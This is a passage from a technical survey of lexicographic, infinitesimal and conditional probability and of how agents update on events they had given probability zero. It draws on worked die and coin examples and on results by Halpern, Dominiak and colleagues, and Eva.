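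It seems worth letting tiers overlap, so that a state can have positive probability in more than one, whenever choices matter, and keeping them separate if the model is used only to describe what the agent believes after a surprise. Separate tiers would be simplest, and Hammond admits that they look natural at first, since a state that already has positive probability doesn't seem to need more. But he points out that Blume and colleagues found games in which requiring separate tiers rules out every equilibrium of the lexicographic kind they were studying. The requirement also causes trouble when independent events are combined.

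### The same list, used differently

Even with separate tiers, a ranked list and a conditional probability function are equivalent only as descriptions of belief, and Dominiak and colleagues stress that they lead to different choices. An agent who uses the whole list breaks ties between options now by consulting the later measures. An agent with conditional probabilities, as they model her, maximizes ordinary expected utility under the one measure that fits what she currently knows, and ignores the others until something happens that she had given probability zero.

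The two agents differ on the earlier bets x, which wins on face 1, and y, which wins on face 1 or any edge. The first agent prefers y before the roll. The second is indifferent before the roll and comes to prefer y only if she hears that the die landed on an edge. The second agent's preferences satisfy the usual continuity axiom, but the first agent's don't. According to Dominiak and colleagues, the two kinds of preference coincide only if the first measure gives every state positive probability.

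So the forms are not simply ordered from poorer to richer. Halpern acknowledges this, crediting Geir Asheim and Andrés Perea with the point that conditional probabilities can represent some conditional preferences that lists and infinitesimals cannot. But the second agent's indifference is also the failure of admissibility that led people to replace ordinary probabilities. Someone who wants to rank y above x before the roll has to use the whole list or infinitesimals.

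### Which translations lose information

Halpern's theorems depend on how many states there are and on whether the probabilities are countably additive. For infinite spaces, he relaxes the requirement that supports not overlap. Let us call a list of measures separated if each measure after the first assigns probability 1 to some event to which all earlier measures assign probability 0. With finitely many states, a list is separated exactly when the supports of its measures do not overlap.

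| Forms compared | Finitely many states | Infinitely many states, countably additive | Infinitely many states, finitely additive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated lists and Popper spaces | One-to-one | One-to-one | Every list has its own Popper space, but some Popper spaces have no list |
| All ranked lists and infinitesimal measures, treating any that rank all bets alike as the same | One-to-one | Every list has an infinitesimal measure, but some infinitesimal measures have no list | Same as with countable additivity |
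| Infinitesimal measures and Popper spaces, ignoring infinitesimal differences in conditional probabilities | One-to-one | One-to-one | One-to-one |

For finite state spaces, Halpern extends work by Hammond and by Blume and colleagues. Blume and colleagues had shown that lists and infinitesimals can represent the same preferences, but left open whether the infinitesimal measure might have to change with the agent's utility function. Halpern shows that one measure works for every utility function, and that no list needs more measures than there are states.

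Spohn proved the one-to-one match between separated lists and countably additive Popper spaces in 1986. The match depends on the relaxed definition. For example, if a dart lands at random between 0 and 1, a list can start with the uniform measure, followed by a measure for each point, each in its own tier. This list is separated because each point has probability zero under the uniform measure. But the measures can't have non-overlapping supports, because the points together fill the whole interval and leave nothing for the uniform measure.

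On this list, one of the points 1/4 and 3/4 is infinitely more likely than the other, whereas Hájek was sure that they are equally likely. Countable additivity rules out every two points being equally likely. If any two points were equally likely given that the dart hit one of them, then given that it hit a point in an infinite sequence, all the points in the sequence would have the same probability. Those probabilities would sum to zero or infinity, but they have to sum to 1.

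Without countable additivity, we can treat all outcomes equally, but then some Popper spaces have no matching list. In an example Halpern credits to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, someone picks a natural number, and the only events are finite sets and sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. Given a finite set, every number in it is equally likely. Given a set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, every finite set has probability zero. No list can match these probabilities, because the first measure to give any finite set positive probability would have to give every number the same positive probability, and enough of them would add up to more than 1. With infinitesimals, each number can have probability ε, as before. Rényi's ranked list also works, because its second measure can have an infinite total and so can count the members of a set.

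A list of measures also can't represent another of Halpern's examples, but for a different reason. In this example, each number is infinitely more likely than every smaller number. The list would need the measure for 8 to come before the one for 7, the one for 9 before the one for 8, and so on without end, so none of these measures could come before all the others. Infinitesimals again work, because we can give n the probability δ/εⁿ, where δ is infinitely small compared with every power of ε.

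One might hope that countable additivity would at least bring lists and infinitesimals back together. It doesn't, though it takes some care even to say what countable additivity means for infinitesimals. The sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... should approach 1, but 1 − ε is also larger than all of them, and so is 1 − 3ε, so 1 is not their least upper bound. Halpern therefore takes limits separately for each power of ε. He then gives a sequence of states these probabilities:

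1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, ...

A list of measures that ranked all bets the same way would have to start with the one that assigns the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To break ties correctly, the next measure that differs from the first would have to add a fixed positive multiple of the coefficient of ε to each of these probabilities. But the coefficients shrink much more slowly than the probabilities, so however small the multiple, some state far enough along the sequence would have a negative probability.

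The last row of the table looks like the most complete equivalence. The philosopher Vann McGee proved much of it in 1994 and concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing". His conclusion seems right for beliefs given evidence but wrong for bets. Halpern disagrees with it, and the two-state example supports him. If we ignore infinitesimal differences, the measure with (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2 becomes the same as the one with 1/2 and 1/2, even though agents who hold them choose differently.

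### Infinitesimals built from finite samples

Halpern's theorems allow any additive measure with infinitesimal values. In *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten (2016) ask whether the match with Popper functions still holds in a more restrictive theory, non-Archimedean probability (NAP). In NAP, every outcome has a positive real weight. An event's probability is a generalized limit of its share of the weight in finite samples of outcomes, as the samples grow to include every outcome.

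For every finitely additive Popper function, there is a NAP function whose conditional probabilities are all infinitely close to the Popper function's. The converse holds as long as the NAP function gives every possible event a positive probability. But the NAP function may need a different set of outcomes from the Popper function. On the die's 26 states, for instance, the largest finite sample is the whole set, so NAP gives ordinary real probabilities and no edge can be infinitely less likely than a face.

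Their solution replaces each state with infinitely many copies and restricts which finite samples count. States in the same tier must have equally many copies in a sample, and a state in a higher tier must have more than the square of the number that a state in a lower tier has. If a sample contains n copies of each edge, it contains more than n² copies of each face. With weights of 1/12 for an edge copy and 1/6 for a face copy, the odds of a particular edge against a particular face are below

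(n/12)/(n²/6) = 1/(2n),

which falls below every positive real number as the samples grow.

This answers the worry that the axioms for Popper functions might allow functions that don't deserve to be called probabilities. If NAP functions are acceptable, Popper functions must be at least close to acceptable. But this is a complicated way to model a die. The copies don't correspond to anything in the problem, and a list of three measures works just as well.

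Brickhill and Horsten also prove that we can compare the probabilities in NAP lexicographically, at least when all outcomes have equal weight. They write each probability as a series of real multiples of smaller and smaller infinitesimals, and the first term where two series differ determines which probability is larger. This is consistent with Halpern's result that the lottery on the natural numbers has no ranked list, because the multiples can be negative and so need not form a list of probability measures. For example, "any number except 7" has probability 1 − ε, so its coefficient of ε is −1, which no probability measure can assign.

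### Keeping only the power of ε

If we only need separate tiers, we can simplify further. In Hammond's formula for a list without overlaps, each state's probability is a real number times a power of ε, divided by a total common to all states. If we keep only the exponent of ε, we get a ranking function of the kind Spohn introduced. A face has rank 0, an edge 1 and a corner 2, and states with higher ranks are more surprising. The rank of an event is the lowest rank among its states. To find the rank of A given B, we subtract the rank of B from the rank of "A and B".

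An agent with these ranks can still learn from surprises. If she hears that the die landed on an edge or a corner, edges drop to rank 0 and corners to rank 1, so she now expects an edge. This may be all she needs for default reasoning.

Like Lewis's ordering, ranks don't record the odds within a tier, so an agent who uses them can't tell whether a $1 bet on face 1 is worth less than a $1 bet on a set of five faces. In the two-state example, both states have rank 0, so the slight preference for state 1 disappears, as it did with conditional probabilities.

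Ranks include the size of the gaps between outcomes, which a ranked list leaves out. Moving the corners from rank 2 to rank 5 changes the ranking function, but the list still has faces first, edges second and corners third. The size of the gap makes no difference to a bet on a single roll, but it can matter when we combine independent surprises, for example to judge whether two edge landings in two rolls are more or less likely than one corner.

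### Matching the form to the task

For a finite problem, it seems best to start with separate tiers and the odds within each, because they are short to write and easy to convert to the other forms. The modeller can then let the tiers overlap if the agent has slight preferences like the one between the two states. Infinitesimals are worth the extra algebra when the model has to multiply probabilities or spread them evenly over infinitely many outcomes. Hammond thinks the need to multiply independent probabilities is reason enough to use infinitesimals for decision trees and games. But the modeller has to choose particular infinitesimals, and many different choices fit the same preferences between bets.

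| Form | What it records | What it cannot record | Tasks it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked list of measures | Tiers, the odds within them and, if supports overlap, slight preferences between states | The size of the gaps between tiers; a lottery on the natural numbers in which every number is possible and equally likely | Choosing between bets when there are finitely many states |
| Primitive conditional probability | Beliefs given each condition, including null ones | Infinitesimal differences between states in the same tier | Stating what an agent believes after a surprise; agents who stay indifferent until one happens |
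| Infinitesimal probabilities | Everything a ranked list records, plus the size of the gaps | Indifference between two bets now that turns into a preference after a surprise | Multiplying independent probabilities; infinitely many equally likely outcomes |
| Ranking function | The tier of each event and the size of the gaps | The odds within a tier, and so expected utilities | Default reasoning, where only the most normal states matter |

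## Updating on an event that had probability zero

An agent who learns that a null event has happened can work out her new beliefs in any of the forms above. With a ranked list, she applies Bayes' rule to the first measure that gives the evidence positive probability. With infinitesimals, she takes the standard part of the ratio that defines conditional probability. With only a comparative ranking, she keeps her existing order of the events that fit the evidence. Deciding what to keep in case she is surprised again, and which hypotheses she can safely put in a lower tier, is harder than these calculations.

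### A fixed order of fallbacks

The worn coin described by Dominiak and colleagues is a good test of how a ranked list handles different evidence. The agent has three measures, which we can call the face, edge and spot measures. The edge measure assigns 7/8 to the thick part and 1/8 to the thin part, and the other two are evenly split. The agent uses the edge measure only if the evidence rules out both faces, and the spot measure only if it also rules out the whole edge.

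| What she hears | Measure she uses | Her new probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not heads | Face | Tails 1 |
| Neither heads nor tails | Edge | Thick part 7/8, thin part 1/8 |
| The thin part or a marked spot | Edge | Thin part 1 |
| A marked spot | Spot | Each spot 1/2 |

In the third row she uses the edge measure because it comes earlier, even though the spot measure gave the evidence probability 1. Dominiak and colleagues call this rule ordered surprises.

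Infinitesimals lead to the same answer. If the edge as a whole has probability ε and the marked spots together have ε², the thin part has ε/8. Its probability given the thin part or a marked spot is

(ε/8)/(ε/8 + ε²) = 1/(1 + 8ε),

and the standard part of this is 1.

Kreps and Wilson suggested a similar rule for games in 1982, in which a player who sees a move her beliefs had excluded switches to her second most likely hypothesis about how the others are playing, then to her third, and so on. Dominiak and colleagues prove that this kind of updating is equivalent to a conditional probability system. More exactly, a rule that gives the agent a probability measure for every possible piece of evidence comes from an ordered list of measures if and only if it always gives the evidence probability 1 and obeys the chain rule.

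We have already seen how to build the list from the conditional probabilities, by removing the support of each measure in turn. For the other direction, suppose G is part of F, F is part of E, and the agent updates by going down a list. The chain rule requires that

P(G given E) = P(G given F) × P(F given E).

If G has positive probability given E, the measure she uses for E gives F and G positive probability. Every earlier measure gives E zero, and so gives every part of E zero. She therefore uses the same measure for E and F, and the equation holds by ordinary arithmetic with ratios. If G has probability zero given E, we need one of the factors on the right to be zero. Either F has probability zero given E, or she uses the same measure for F as for E, which gives G zero.

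Because of the chain rule, an agent ends up with the same probabilities whether her evidence arrives all at once or in stages. If she hears "neither heads nor tails" and later "not the thick part", she ends up certain of the thin part, just as she would if she had heard both together.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of preferences. Suppose the agent has learned E, and A is a part of E that isn't Savage-null for her at that point. Her preference between two acts that differ only on A must then match the preference she would have after learning A. Dynamic consistency usually requires this only for events that weren't null at the start. Dominiak and colleagues extend the requirement to every stage of surprise. They show that, for an agent who maximizes expected utility at each stage and ignores states her evidence has ruled out, the extended requirement is exactly what ordered updating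 requires.

### Letting the measures compete

An agent might prefer to choose her next measure after seeing how well each one predicted the evidence. Ortoleva (2012) proposes such a rule, the hypothesis-testing model, in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*. The agent has a weight for each measure and a threshold for how unlikely evidence must be before she reconsiders her measure. If her current measure gave the evidence a probability above the threshold, she applies Bayes' rule as usual. Otherwise she multiplies each measure's weight by the probability it gave the evidence, adopts the measure with the highest product, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

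Dominiak and colleagues apply this to the same coin, with a threshold of zero and weights of 1/2 for the face measure, 1/3 for the edge measure and 1/6 for the spot measure. Whenever the evidence excludes both faces, only the edge and spot measures remain as candidates.

| What she hears | Product for the edge measure | Product for the spot measure | Her new probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
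| Neither heads nor tails | 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 | 1 × 1/6 = 1/6 | Thick part 7/8, thin part 1/8 |
| The thin part or a marked spot | 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24 | 1 × 1/6 = 1/6 | Each spot 1/2 |

These answers break the chain rule. Given neither heads nor tails, the thin part has probability 1/8. But given either the thin part or a marked spot, the thin part has probability zero, so the product in the chain rule is 0 × 1/8 = 0 instead of 1/8.

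The agent's final beliefs can now depend on whether she receives evidence in stages or all at once. Suppose she hears "neither heads nor tails" and takes the edge measure as her new starting point. If she then hears "not the thick part", she applies Bayes' rule, because the edge measure gave this a probability of 1/8, which is above the threshold. She becomes certain that the coin landed on the thin part. If she had heard both facts at once, she would have been certain that it landed on a marked spot.

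A Bayesian who regarded the weights as probabilities would keep both measures. She would put the odds of the thin part against a marked spot at 1/24 to 1/6, which gives the thin part a probability of 1/5. If the weights are supposed to express degrees of belief, her answer seems better than keeping only one measure. The hypothesis-testing model makes more sense as a description of someone who works with one theory at a time and occasionally replaces it.

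The ordered agent disagrees with both of them about the coin. She thinks a marked spot is infinitely less likely than any part of the edge, and a weight half as large as the edge measure's doesn't express that. We can make the hypothesis-testing agent agree with her by changing the weights. The smallest positive probability the edge measure assigns to any event is 1/8, and the spot measure can't assign more than 1. So if the edge measure has more than eight times the spot measure's weight, the agent selects it over the spot measure whenever the evidence leaves any part of the edge possible. Weights of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 are enough. Dominiak and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for every ordered list over finitely many states, which makes ordered updating a special case of hypothesis testing with a threshold of zero.

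Dominiak and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent goes down a fixed list of measures and stops at the first one that gives the evidence more than some threshold. If the threshold is positive, she can abandon her measure after evidence that was merely unlikely. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, the edge measure's 1/8 for "the thin part or a marked spot" is too low, so she moves on to the spot measure. She would need another measure for the thin part alone, since no measure on the list gives it more than 0.2.

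### Changing beliefs as little as possible

*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) proposes that an agent stay as close as possible to her prior beliefs, which may seem to remove the need for either a fixed order or weights. After learning E, she considers every probability measure that gives E probability 1 and adopts the one closest to her prior. She may use any notion of distance under which no other measure is as close to the prior as the prior itself.

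Bayes' rule is one result. Suppose the prior gives state i probability μᵢ and a candidate gives it πᵢ, and let the distance be

−Σ μᵢ σ(πᵢ/μᵢ),

where σ is a strictly increasing and strictly concave function. Because σ is concave, the distance is smallest when πᵢ/μᵢ is the same for every state that the evidence leaves open, and Bayes' rule keeps this ratio constant. But the formula requires us to divide by μᵢ, so it needs an addition for null states.

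The agent can also keep a second measure in reserve. She treats any candidate confined to null states as farther away than every candidate that overlaps with her prior. If the evidence leaves only candidates confined to null states, she measures distance from the reserve measure instead. She therefore applies Bayes' rule to the prior when she can and to the reserve measure when she can't, as she would with a ranked list of two measures. Dominiak and colleagues give distances that extend this to longer lists.

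Choosing the closest measure by ordinary straight-line distance also gives an answer for every event. The agent takes the probability she had given to the states now ruled out and divides it equally among the states that remain. If she hears that the coin landed on neither face, she gives the thick part, the thin part and each marked spot 1/4. If she hears only that it didn't land heads, she gives tails 0.6 and each of the other four states 0.1. This rule is useless for the agents in question, because she had thought tails infinitely more likely than those four states together, and nothing she heard counted against tails.

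Dominiak and colleagues prove that minimum-distance updating and hypothesis testing allow exactly the same patterns of preference. Both forbid a certain kind of cycle. Suppose that after learning A, the agent thinks only states in B are possible, and that after learning B, she thinks only states in A are possible. Then both of these beliefs are candidates whichever event she learns. Each must be at least as close to the prior as the other, and since there is only one closest candidate, they must be the same belief. Ordered updating adds the chain rule to this requirement.

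"Change as little as possible" gives little guidance when the evidence is null. Every candidate gives probability 1 to evidence that the prior gave zero, and the prior doesn't indicate which candidate is better. The distance has to supply that information, just as the order of the list or the weights did. For a modeller who can question the agent, a list of measures seems easier to check than a distance.

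### Updating a ranking without numbers

Suppose the agent has only comparisons between events. Eva (2023), in *Comparative Learning*, proposes that she update them by a rule called comparative conditionalization:

After learning E, A is at least as likely as B if and only if "A and E" was at least as likely as "B and E" before.

A Bayesian's comparisons change in just this way, because dividing both probabilities by P(E) doesn't affect which is larger. But an agent might have comparisons without having numerical probabilities, so Eva gives an argument that uses only comparisons.

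Eva's main premise is that if events A and B both entail the evidence E, learning E and nothing else shouldn't change how an agent compares A and B. Suppose someone thinks Alice is at least as likely to be in Falmouth as in Redruth, both towns in Cornwall, and then learns only that she is in Cornwall. They have learned nothing about where in Cornwall she is, so Eva concludes that their comparison between the two towns should stay as it was.

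The rule follows from Eva's premise. Once the agent has learned E, she is as sure of E as of anything, so she considers A exactly as likely as "A and E", and B exactly as likely as "B and E". Comparing A with B is therefore the same as comparing "A and E" with "B and E". Both of these events entail E, so by the premise she must compare them as she did before learning E. Eva proves that no other rule satisfies the premise in general, assuming three modest conditions on rankings: the certain event must be more likely than the impossible one, an event can't be more likely than something it entails, and an agent who has ruled out C occurring without A can ignore A when comparing parts of C. He doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of events or that any probability measure fits her ranking.

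Eva thinks this argument is stronger than the corresponding one for Bayes' rule. If an agent assigns three states probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and then learns that the first is false, Bayes' rule raises the others to 2/3 and 1/3. This preserves their two-to-one ratio but raises one by 1/3 and the other by only 1/6. The agent could instead raise both by 1/4, to 7/12 and 5/12. Each update favors neither state in one sense, so "favor neither" has two readings for numerical probabilities. Eva argues that it has only one for comparisons.

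For the coin, minimizing straight-line distance meant raising the probability of each remaining state by the same amount. This preserves the ranking in Eva's example, but not in every case. Suppose the agent with the edge-landing die learns that it has landed on face 1 or on an edge. If she shares the lost 5/6 equally among the 13 remaining states, face 1 ends up with a probability of 3/13 and the edges together with 10/13. Face 1 was previously more likely than all the edges together, so comparative conditionalization, though weaker than Bayes' rule, rules out this update.

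The rule can handle an event of probability zero if the agent ranked that event above the impossible event. If she ranked every edge of the die above the impossible event, she can learn that the die landed on an edge and go on comparing the edges as before. If she ranked "the die lands on an edge" as only as likely as the impossible event, the same was true of every part of it. The rule then makes all events equally likely, including the certain one and the impossible one. Eva sets this case aside by assuming that the evidence always starts out more likely than the impossible event. He observes that we can't simply blame the ratio formula for the gap, because the rule involves no division.

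That observation seems correct, and it makes regularity more important to this project than to Eva's. He rejects regularity because an agent who learns E for certain no longer ranks "not E" above the impossible event. The die agent can still accept a version of it, on which she ranks an event above the impossible one as long as her evidence hasn't excluded it. She can then learn things for certain and still update on any event her evidence leaves open. An agent who ranks the die landing on an edge equally with the impossible event needs the conditional comparisons described earlier.

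The updated ranking also has the original ranking's weakness. After she learns "face 1 or an edge", it doesn't show that she is practically certain of face 1.

### Keeping something for the next surprise

Suppose the die agent hears that the die landed on an edge or a corner. As before, the standard parts of her new probabilities are 1/12 for each edge and zero for each corner. She should report these numbers if someone asks what she now believes, but she shouldn't store them in place of the originals. If she did, and then heard that the die landed on a corner, she would have to divide zero by zero again. If she kept the infinitesimals, the ratio formula would give each corner (ε²/8)/ε² = 1/8.

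Blume and colleagues condition the whole ranked list of measures on the evidence, and Halpern extends their definition to infinite lists. The agent discards every measure that gives the evidence probability zero, applies Bayes' rule to each of the others, and keeps them in the same order. When the coin agent hears "the thin part or a marked spot", her new list begins with a measure that is certain of the thin part, followed by the spot measure. The equivalent mistake here would be to keep only the first measure, which would leave her unable to update if she then learned that it wasn't the thin part.

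An agent with a primitive conditional probability function can keep the function and condition it on everything she has learned so far. Taking standard parts loses nothing she needs for this, because the function contains a standard part for every condition, including those that seem impossible after the latest evidence. This helps explain the match between Popper functions and infinitesimal measures in McGee's 1994 paper "Learning the Impossible". Neither form has an advantage for working out what an agent would believe after any evidence the model allows, however surprising. Halpern's objection to treating the two as the same is about ties between bets, so a modeller who cares only about learning can follow McGee.

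None of these procedures helps with evidence that contradicts earlier evidence. If the agent conditions on the die landing on an edge and then hears that it landed on a face, no state fits both reports. The modeller has to anticipate this by including states in which a report is mistaken and deciding how likely such mistakes are.

### Evidence that builds up gradually

Mistaken reports lead to a more serious problem with infinitesimals. When an agent compares two hypotheses H and K in the light of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

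P(H given E)/P(K given E) = P(H)/P(K) × P(E given H)/P(E given K).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given H divided by its probability given K. Suppose H is infinitely less likely than K, so the prior odds ε are infinitesimal, and suppose the likelihood ratio is at most some positive real number L. The posterior odds are then at most Lε, which is also infinitesimal, because if Lε were at least 1/n for some positive integer n, ε would be at least 1/(nL), a positive real number. The standard part of H's probability is therefore still zero.

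More evidence of the same kind doesn't help, because m independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of at most L, have a combined ratio of at most Lᵐ, which is also a real number.

Suppose an agent is almost sure that a coin is fair and assigns an infinitesimal probability ε to its having two heads. Each toss that lands heads doubles the odds in favor of two heads. After 1,000 heads in a row, the odds are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ε, which is still infinitesimal. If she had started at one in a billion, 30 heads would have brought her to roughly even odds, and 40 to odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor.

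Edge landings have the same problem if the agent learns about them from a fallible source. Suppose a witness reports an edge landing 99.9% of the time when there is one, and 0.1% of the time when the die has landed on a face. The likelihood ratio is 999, so the odds of an edge against a face are about 999ε after the report. The agent concludes the witness is wrong. A hundred independent witnesses giving the same report wouldn't change her mind. In the earlier examples, she learned about the edge only because we assumed she was certain of what she heard or saw.

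H can catch up only if K makes the evidence impossible or infinitely unlikely. If the agent turns the coin over and sees a second head, and takes it for granted that she hasn't misseen, the fair coin is out and the odds no longer matter. For the witness, it depends on how unlikely a false report is compared with an edge landing:

| Probability that the witness reports an edge when the die lands on a face | Approximate odds of an edge against a face after the report | What the agent concludes |
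| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 999ε to 1 | The report is false |
| 2ε | 1 to 2 | An edge has probability 1/3 |
| ε² | 1 to ε | The die landed on an edge |

(The last two rows assume that the witness always, or almost always, reports an edge landing when there is one.)

The modeller therefore has to assign a tier to errors of observation as well as to outcomes. If errors have positive real probability, as they do for actual witnesses and instruments, the agent will never believe a report of an outcome that the modeller has put in a lower tier.

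This suggests reserving a lower tier for outcomes that the agent would learn of from evidence that every higher-tier possibility excludes or makes infinitely unlikely. A move that an opponent makes in full view is a reasonable example. Hypotheses that the agent expects to assess from samples, test results or testimony should have positive real probabilities, however small. These include most scientific hypotheses and suspicions of fraud or faulty equipment. The drawback, as noted at the start, is that at any positive real probability, a large enough prize on the hypothesis will change what she chooses.

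The hypothesis-testing model can avoid this drawback, but only with a positive threshold. Suppose the agent's current measure assigns probability one to the coin being fair, and she gives a weight of one in a billion to a measure that assigns probability one to its having two heads. If her threshold is one in a million, she ignores the two-headed coin in all her choices until she has seen 20 heads in a row, which a fair coin produces less than one time in a million. She then multiplies each measure's weight by the probability it gives the run, and keeps the fair coin because 1/2²⁰ is still much more than a billionth. At 30 heads the fair coin's product falls just below a billionth, and she switches. With a threshold of zero she would never switch, since a fair coin can produce any finite run of heads.

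Her hypothesis that the coin has two heads is initially null in her decisions, yet ordinary evidence can make it probable, which no infinitesimal prior allows. But her preferences change in a way she could have foreseen. Before the first toss, she would give away a ticket that pays a fortune if the coin has two heads and lands heads 30 times in a row. After 30 heads, she would pay almost the whole fortune to get it back. Someone who thinks a rational agent should stick to a plan made with full knowledge of what she might learn will prefer to give the hypothesis a small positive real probability.

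### Experiments on surprise

Much laboratory evidence shows that people depart from Bayes' rule, for example by neglecting base rates. Ortoleva treats these departures as a separate problem from the lack of any rule for null events. The evidence gives some support to a positive threshold, and to the distances that Dominiak and colleagues use to model people who overreact or underreact to news. But it does not show how people respond to an event they had given probability zero.

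The closest study, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024), tested reverse Bayesianism, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed from 2013 onward. According to this theory, an agent who discovers a possibility that her model had left out should lower the probabilities of the old possibilities to accommodate it, but keep their relative likelihoods the same. Suppose someone had thought only of heads and tails, at 50% each. If she sees a coin land on its edge and decides that this happens 2% of the time, she should now give heads and tails 49% each.

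An earlier version of the paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, describes two pre-registered experiments in which participants encountered something unforeseen. The participants didn't depart systematically from reverse Bayesianism, and they didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one. Becker and colleagues qualify this result by noting that participants largely kept their old relative likelihoods when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. If a change of regime was possible, participants eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one.

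This bears only indirectly on the models in this section, partly because they cover fewer kinds of unforeseen events. The working paper *Reverse Bayesianism* counts as unforeseen both events that a person knows about but gives probability zero and events that she isn't aware of. The models here cover only the first kind, because an agent can't put an outcome in a lower tier, or give it an infinitesimal probability, if it has never occurred to her.

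The experiments also concern different odds. Reverse Bayesianism is about whether heads and tails stay equally likely after someone sees a coin land on its edge. Ordered surprises and hypothesis testing are about which part of the edge the coin landed on, and the old odds between heads and tails are irrelevant to that. So a person could satisfy reverse Bayesianism and still break the chain rule on null events.

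In the finding about regime change, people seem to behave more like Ortoleva's agent, who uses one model until the evidence against it is strong enough and then replaces it. But an ordinary Bayesian who had given a change of regime a small positive probability would also eventually come to believe it had happened. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how abruptly people switched and whether they had been ignoring the possibility in their earlier choices.

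A more direct test could use a case like the worn coin. Experimenters would tell some participants that it landed on neither face, tell others that it landed on the thin part or a marked spot, and check whether the two sets of answers fit the chain rule. Answers that violated the rule would count against a fixed order of measures, but answers that fit it wouldn't distinguish ordered surprises from ordinary Bayesian updating on very small probabilities, since any real-valued prior that is positive everywhere also obeys the chain rule.

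## Choosing between acts

An agent with a ranked list of measures compares two acts by their expected utilities under the first measure for which those utilities differ. This rule is called lexicographic expected utility. Dictionaries order words similarly, by the first letter at which they differ.

Blume and colleagues describe two bets between which the die agent is never indifferent. Bet x pays $v if the die lands on face 1, and bet y pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. Utility equals the dollar payoff.

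| Bet | Expected utility under the face measure | Expected utility under the edge measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x: $v on face 1 | v/6 | 0 |
| y: $1 on face 2 or any edge | 1/6 | 1 |

If v is more than 1, the agent prefers x based on the face measure alone. If v is less than 1, she prefers y on the same basis. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie on the face measure, and she prefers y based on the edge measure. So as v rises past 1, her preference switches from y to x without passing through indifference.

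With infinitesimals we can say where the switch happens. If the edges together have probability ε and each face has (1 − ε)/6, the bets are worth the same when

v = 1 + 6ε/(1 − ε).

This is more than 1 by an infinitesimal amount, and no sum of money has that value.

### Bets without an exact price

Suppose we offer to sell her bet y. She buys it at exactly 1/6 of a dollar, because at that price she breaks even on the faces and gains 5/6 of a dollar on the edges. She refuses any higher price. If she already owned the bet, she would sell it for anything above 1/6 of a dollar but not for exactly 1/6. No real-valued price makes her indifferent between having the bet and having the money.

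Another ticket pays $1 on face 2 and nothing on the edges. Her threshold is again 1/6, but she refuses to buy at exactly that price because she would lose 1/6 if the die landed on an edge. The two tickets pay differently in twelve states, yet her trading differs only when the price is exactly 1/6. A modeller who infers her probabilities from the prices she will pay therefore learns her first measure and almost nothing about the others.

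In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) imagine that Rene is offered a free ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for each natural number and a prize of $10. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she won't pay anything for it. Chen and Rubio think this preference is rational and conclude that her probability of winning is a positive infinitesimal.

### The axioms

Blume and colleagues assume finitely many states, and let an act yield a lottery with known probabilities in each state. This allows us to mix acts. An equal mixture of x and z, for example, gives the agent in each state a fair coin toss between what x yields there and what z yields. The standard theory then follows from five axioms:

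- Order: the agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- Independence: if she prefers x to y, she also prefers a mixture of x and z to a mixture of y and z in the same proportions. The same holds for indifference.
- Non-triviality: she prefers some act to some other act.
- Archimedean condition: if she prefers x to y and y to z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y and some other mixture is worse. Both mixtures must give x and z a positive chance.
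- State independence: if she prefers one lottery to another given some state, she prefers it given any other state that isn't Savage-null.

The die agent violates the Archimedean condition. She prefers $1 on face 1 to $1 on any edge, and $1 on any edge to nothing. But a mixture of the face ticket and nothing is never worse than the edge ticket, however small the chance of the face ticket.

Blume and colleagues therefore apply the condition only within a single state. Given that the die lands on a particular edge, the agent must be willing to trade a sure $1 for a high enough chance of $10, and unwilling to trade it for a low enough one. The condition doesn't require her to trade a gain she would get if the die landed on a face for one she would get if it landed on an edge.

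With this change, the axioms hold if and only if a utility function and a ranked list of measures represent her preferences by the lexicographic rule. The proof first uses the weakened condition and state independence to find one real-valued utility function that works in every state, so that we can write an act as a row of utilities. A theorem of Hausner (1954) then uses order and independence to represent her preferences by a list of weighted sums of these utilities, compared lexicographically. The weights in the first sum can't be negative, because otherwise a better prize in some state would make an act worse. We rescale them to add up to 1 to get the first measure. Later sums may have negative weights, but we can remove these by adding enough of the earlier measures. This changes no comparison, since a later sum matters only when the earlier ones tie.

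The utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. The shortest list of measures that represents the agent's preferences has no more measures than there are states. The first measure is unique, but any later one can be replaced with a weighted combination of itself and earlier measures, provided that the replaced measure has positive weight and the result is still a probability measure. For the die, the second measure could give each face 1/10 and each edge 1/30, instead of giving each edge 1/12. The second measure is used only to compare acts that have equal expected utility under the first, so the weight on the faces adds the same amount to each act's expected utility. The agent's preferences therefore fix the odds between one edge and another under her second measure, but not the probability of "edge" itself.

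### Removing Savage-null events

These axioms still allow Savage-null states, because the state independence axiom exempts them. For example, the corners are Savage-null when the agent has only the face and edge measures.

The stronger version exempts no states, so an agent who prefers a dollar to nothing given one state must prefer it given every state. Non-triviality guarantees that she has some such preference, so no state can be Savage-null, and every state must have positive probability under at least one measure.

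| | State independence exempts Savage-null states | State independence covers every state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Archimedean condition | One measure, which can give a possible state zero | One measure, positive in every state |
| Archimedean condition within each state | Ranked list, possibly with Savage-null states | Ranked list with no Savage-null states |

Admissibility follows in both cells on the right. For a ranked list of measures, suppose x is at least as good as y in every state and better in state s. Then x's expected utility is at least as high as y's under every measure, and higher under the first measure that gives s positive probability. So x's expected utility is higher under the first measure where the two differ.

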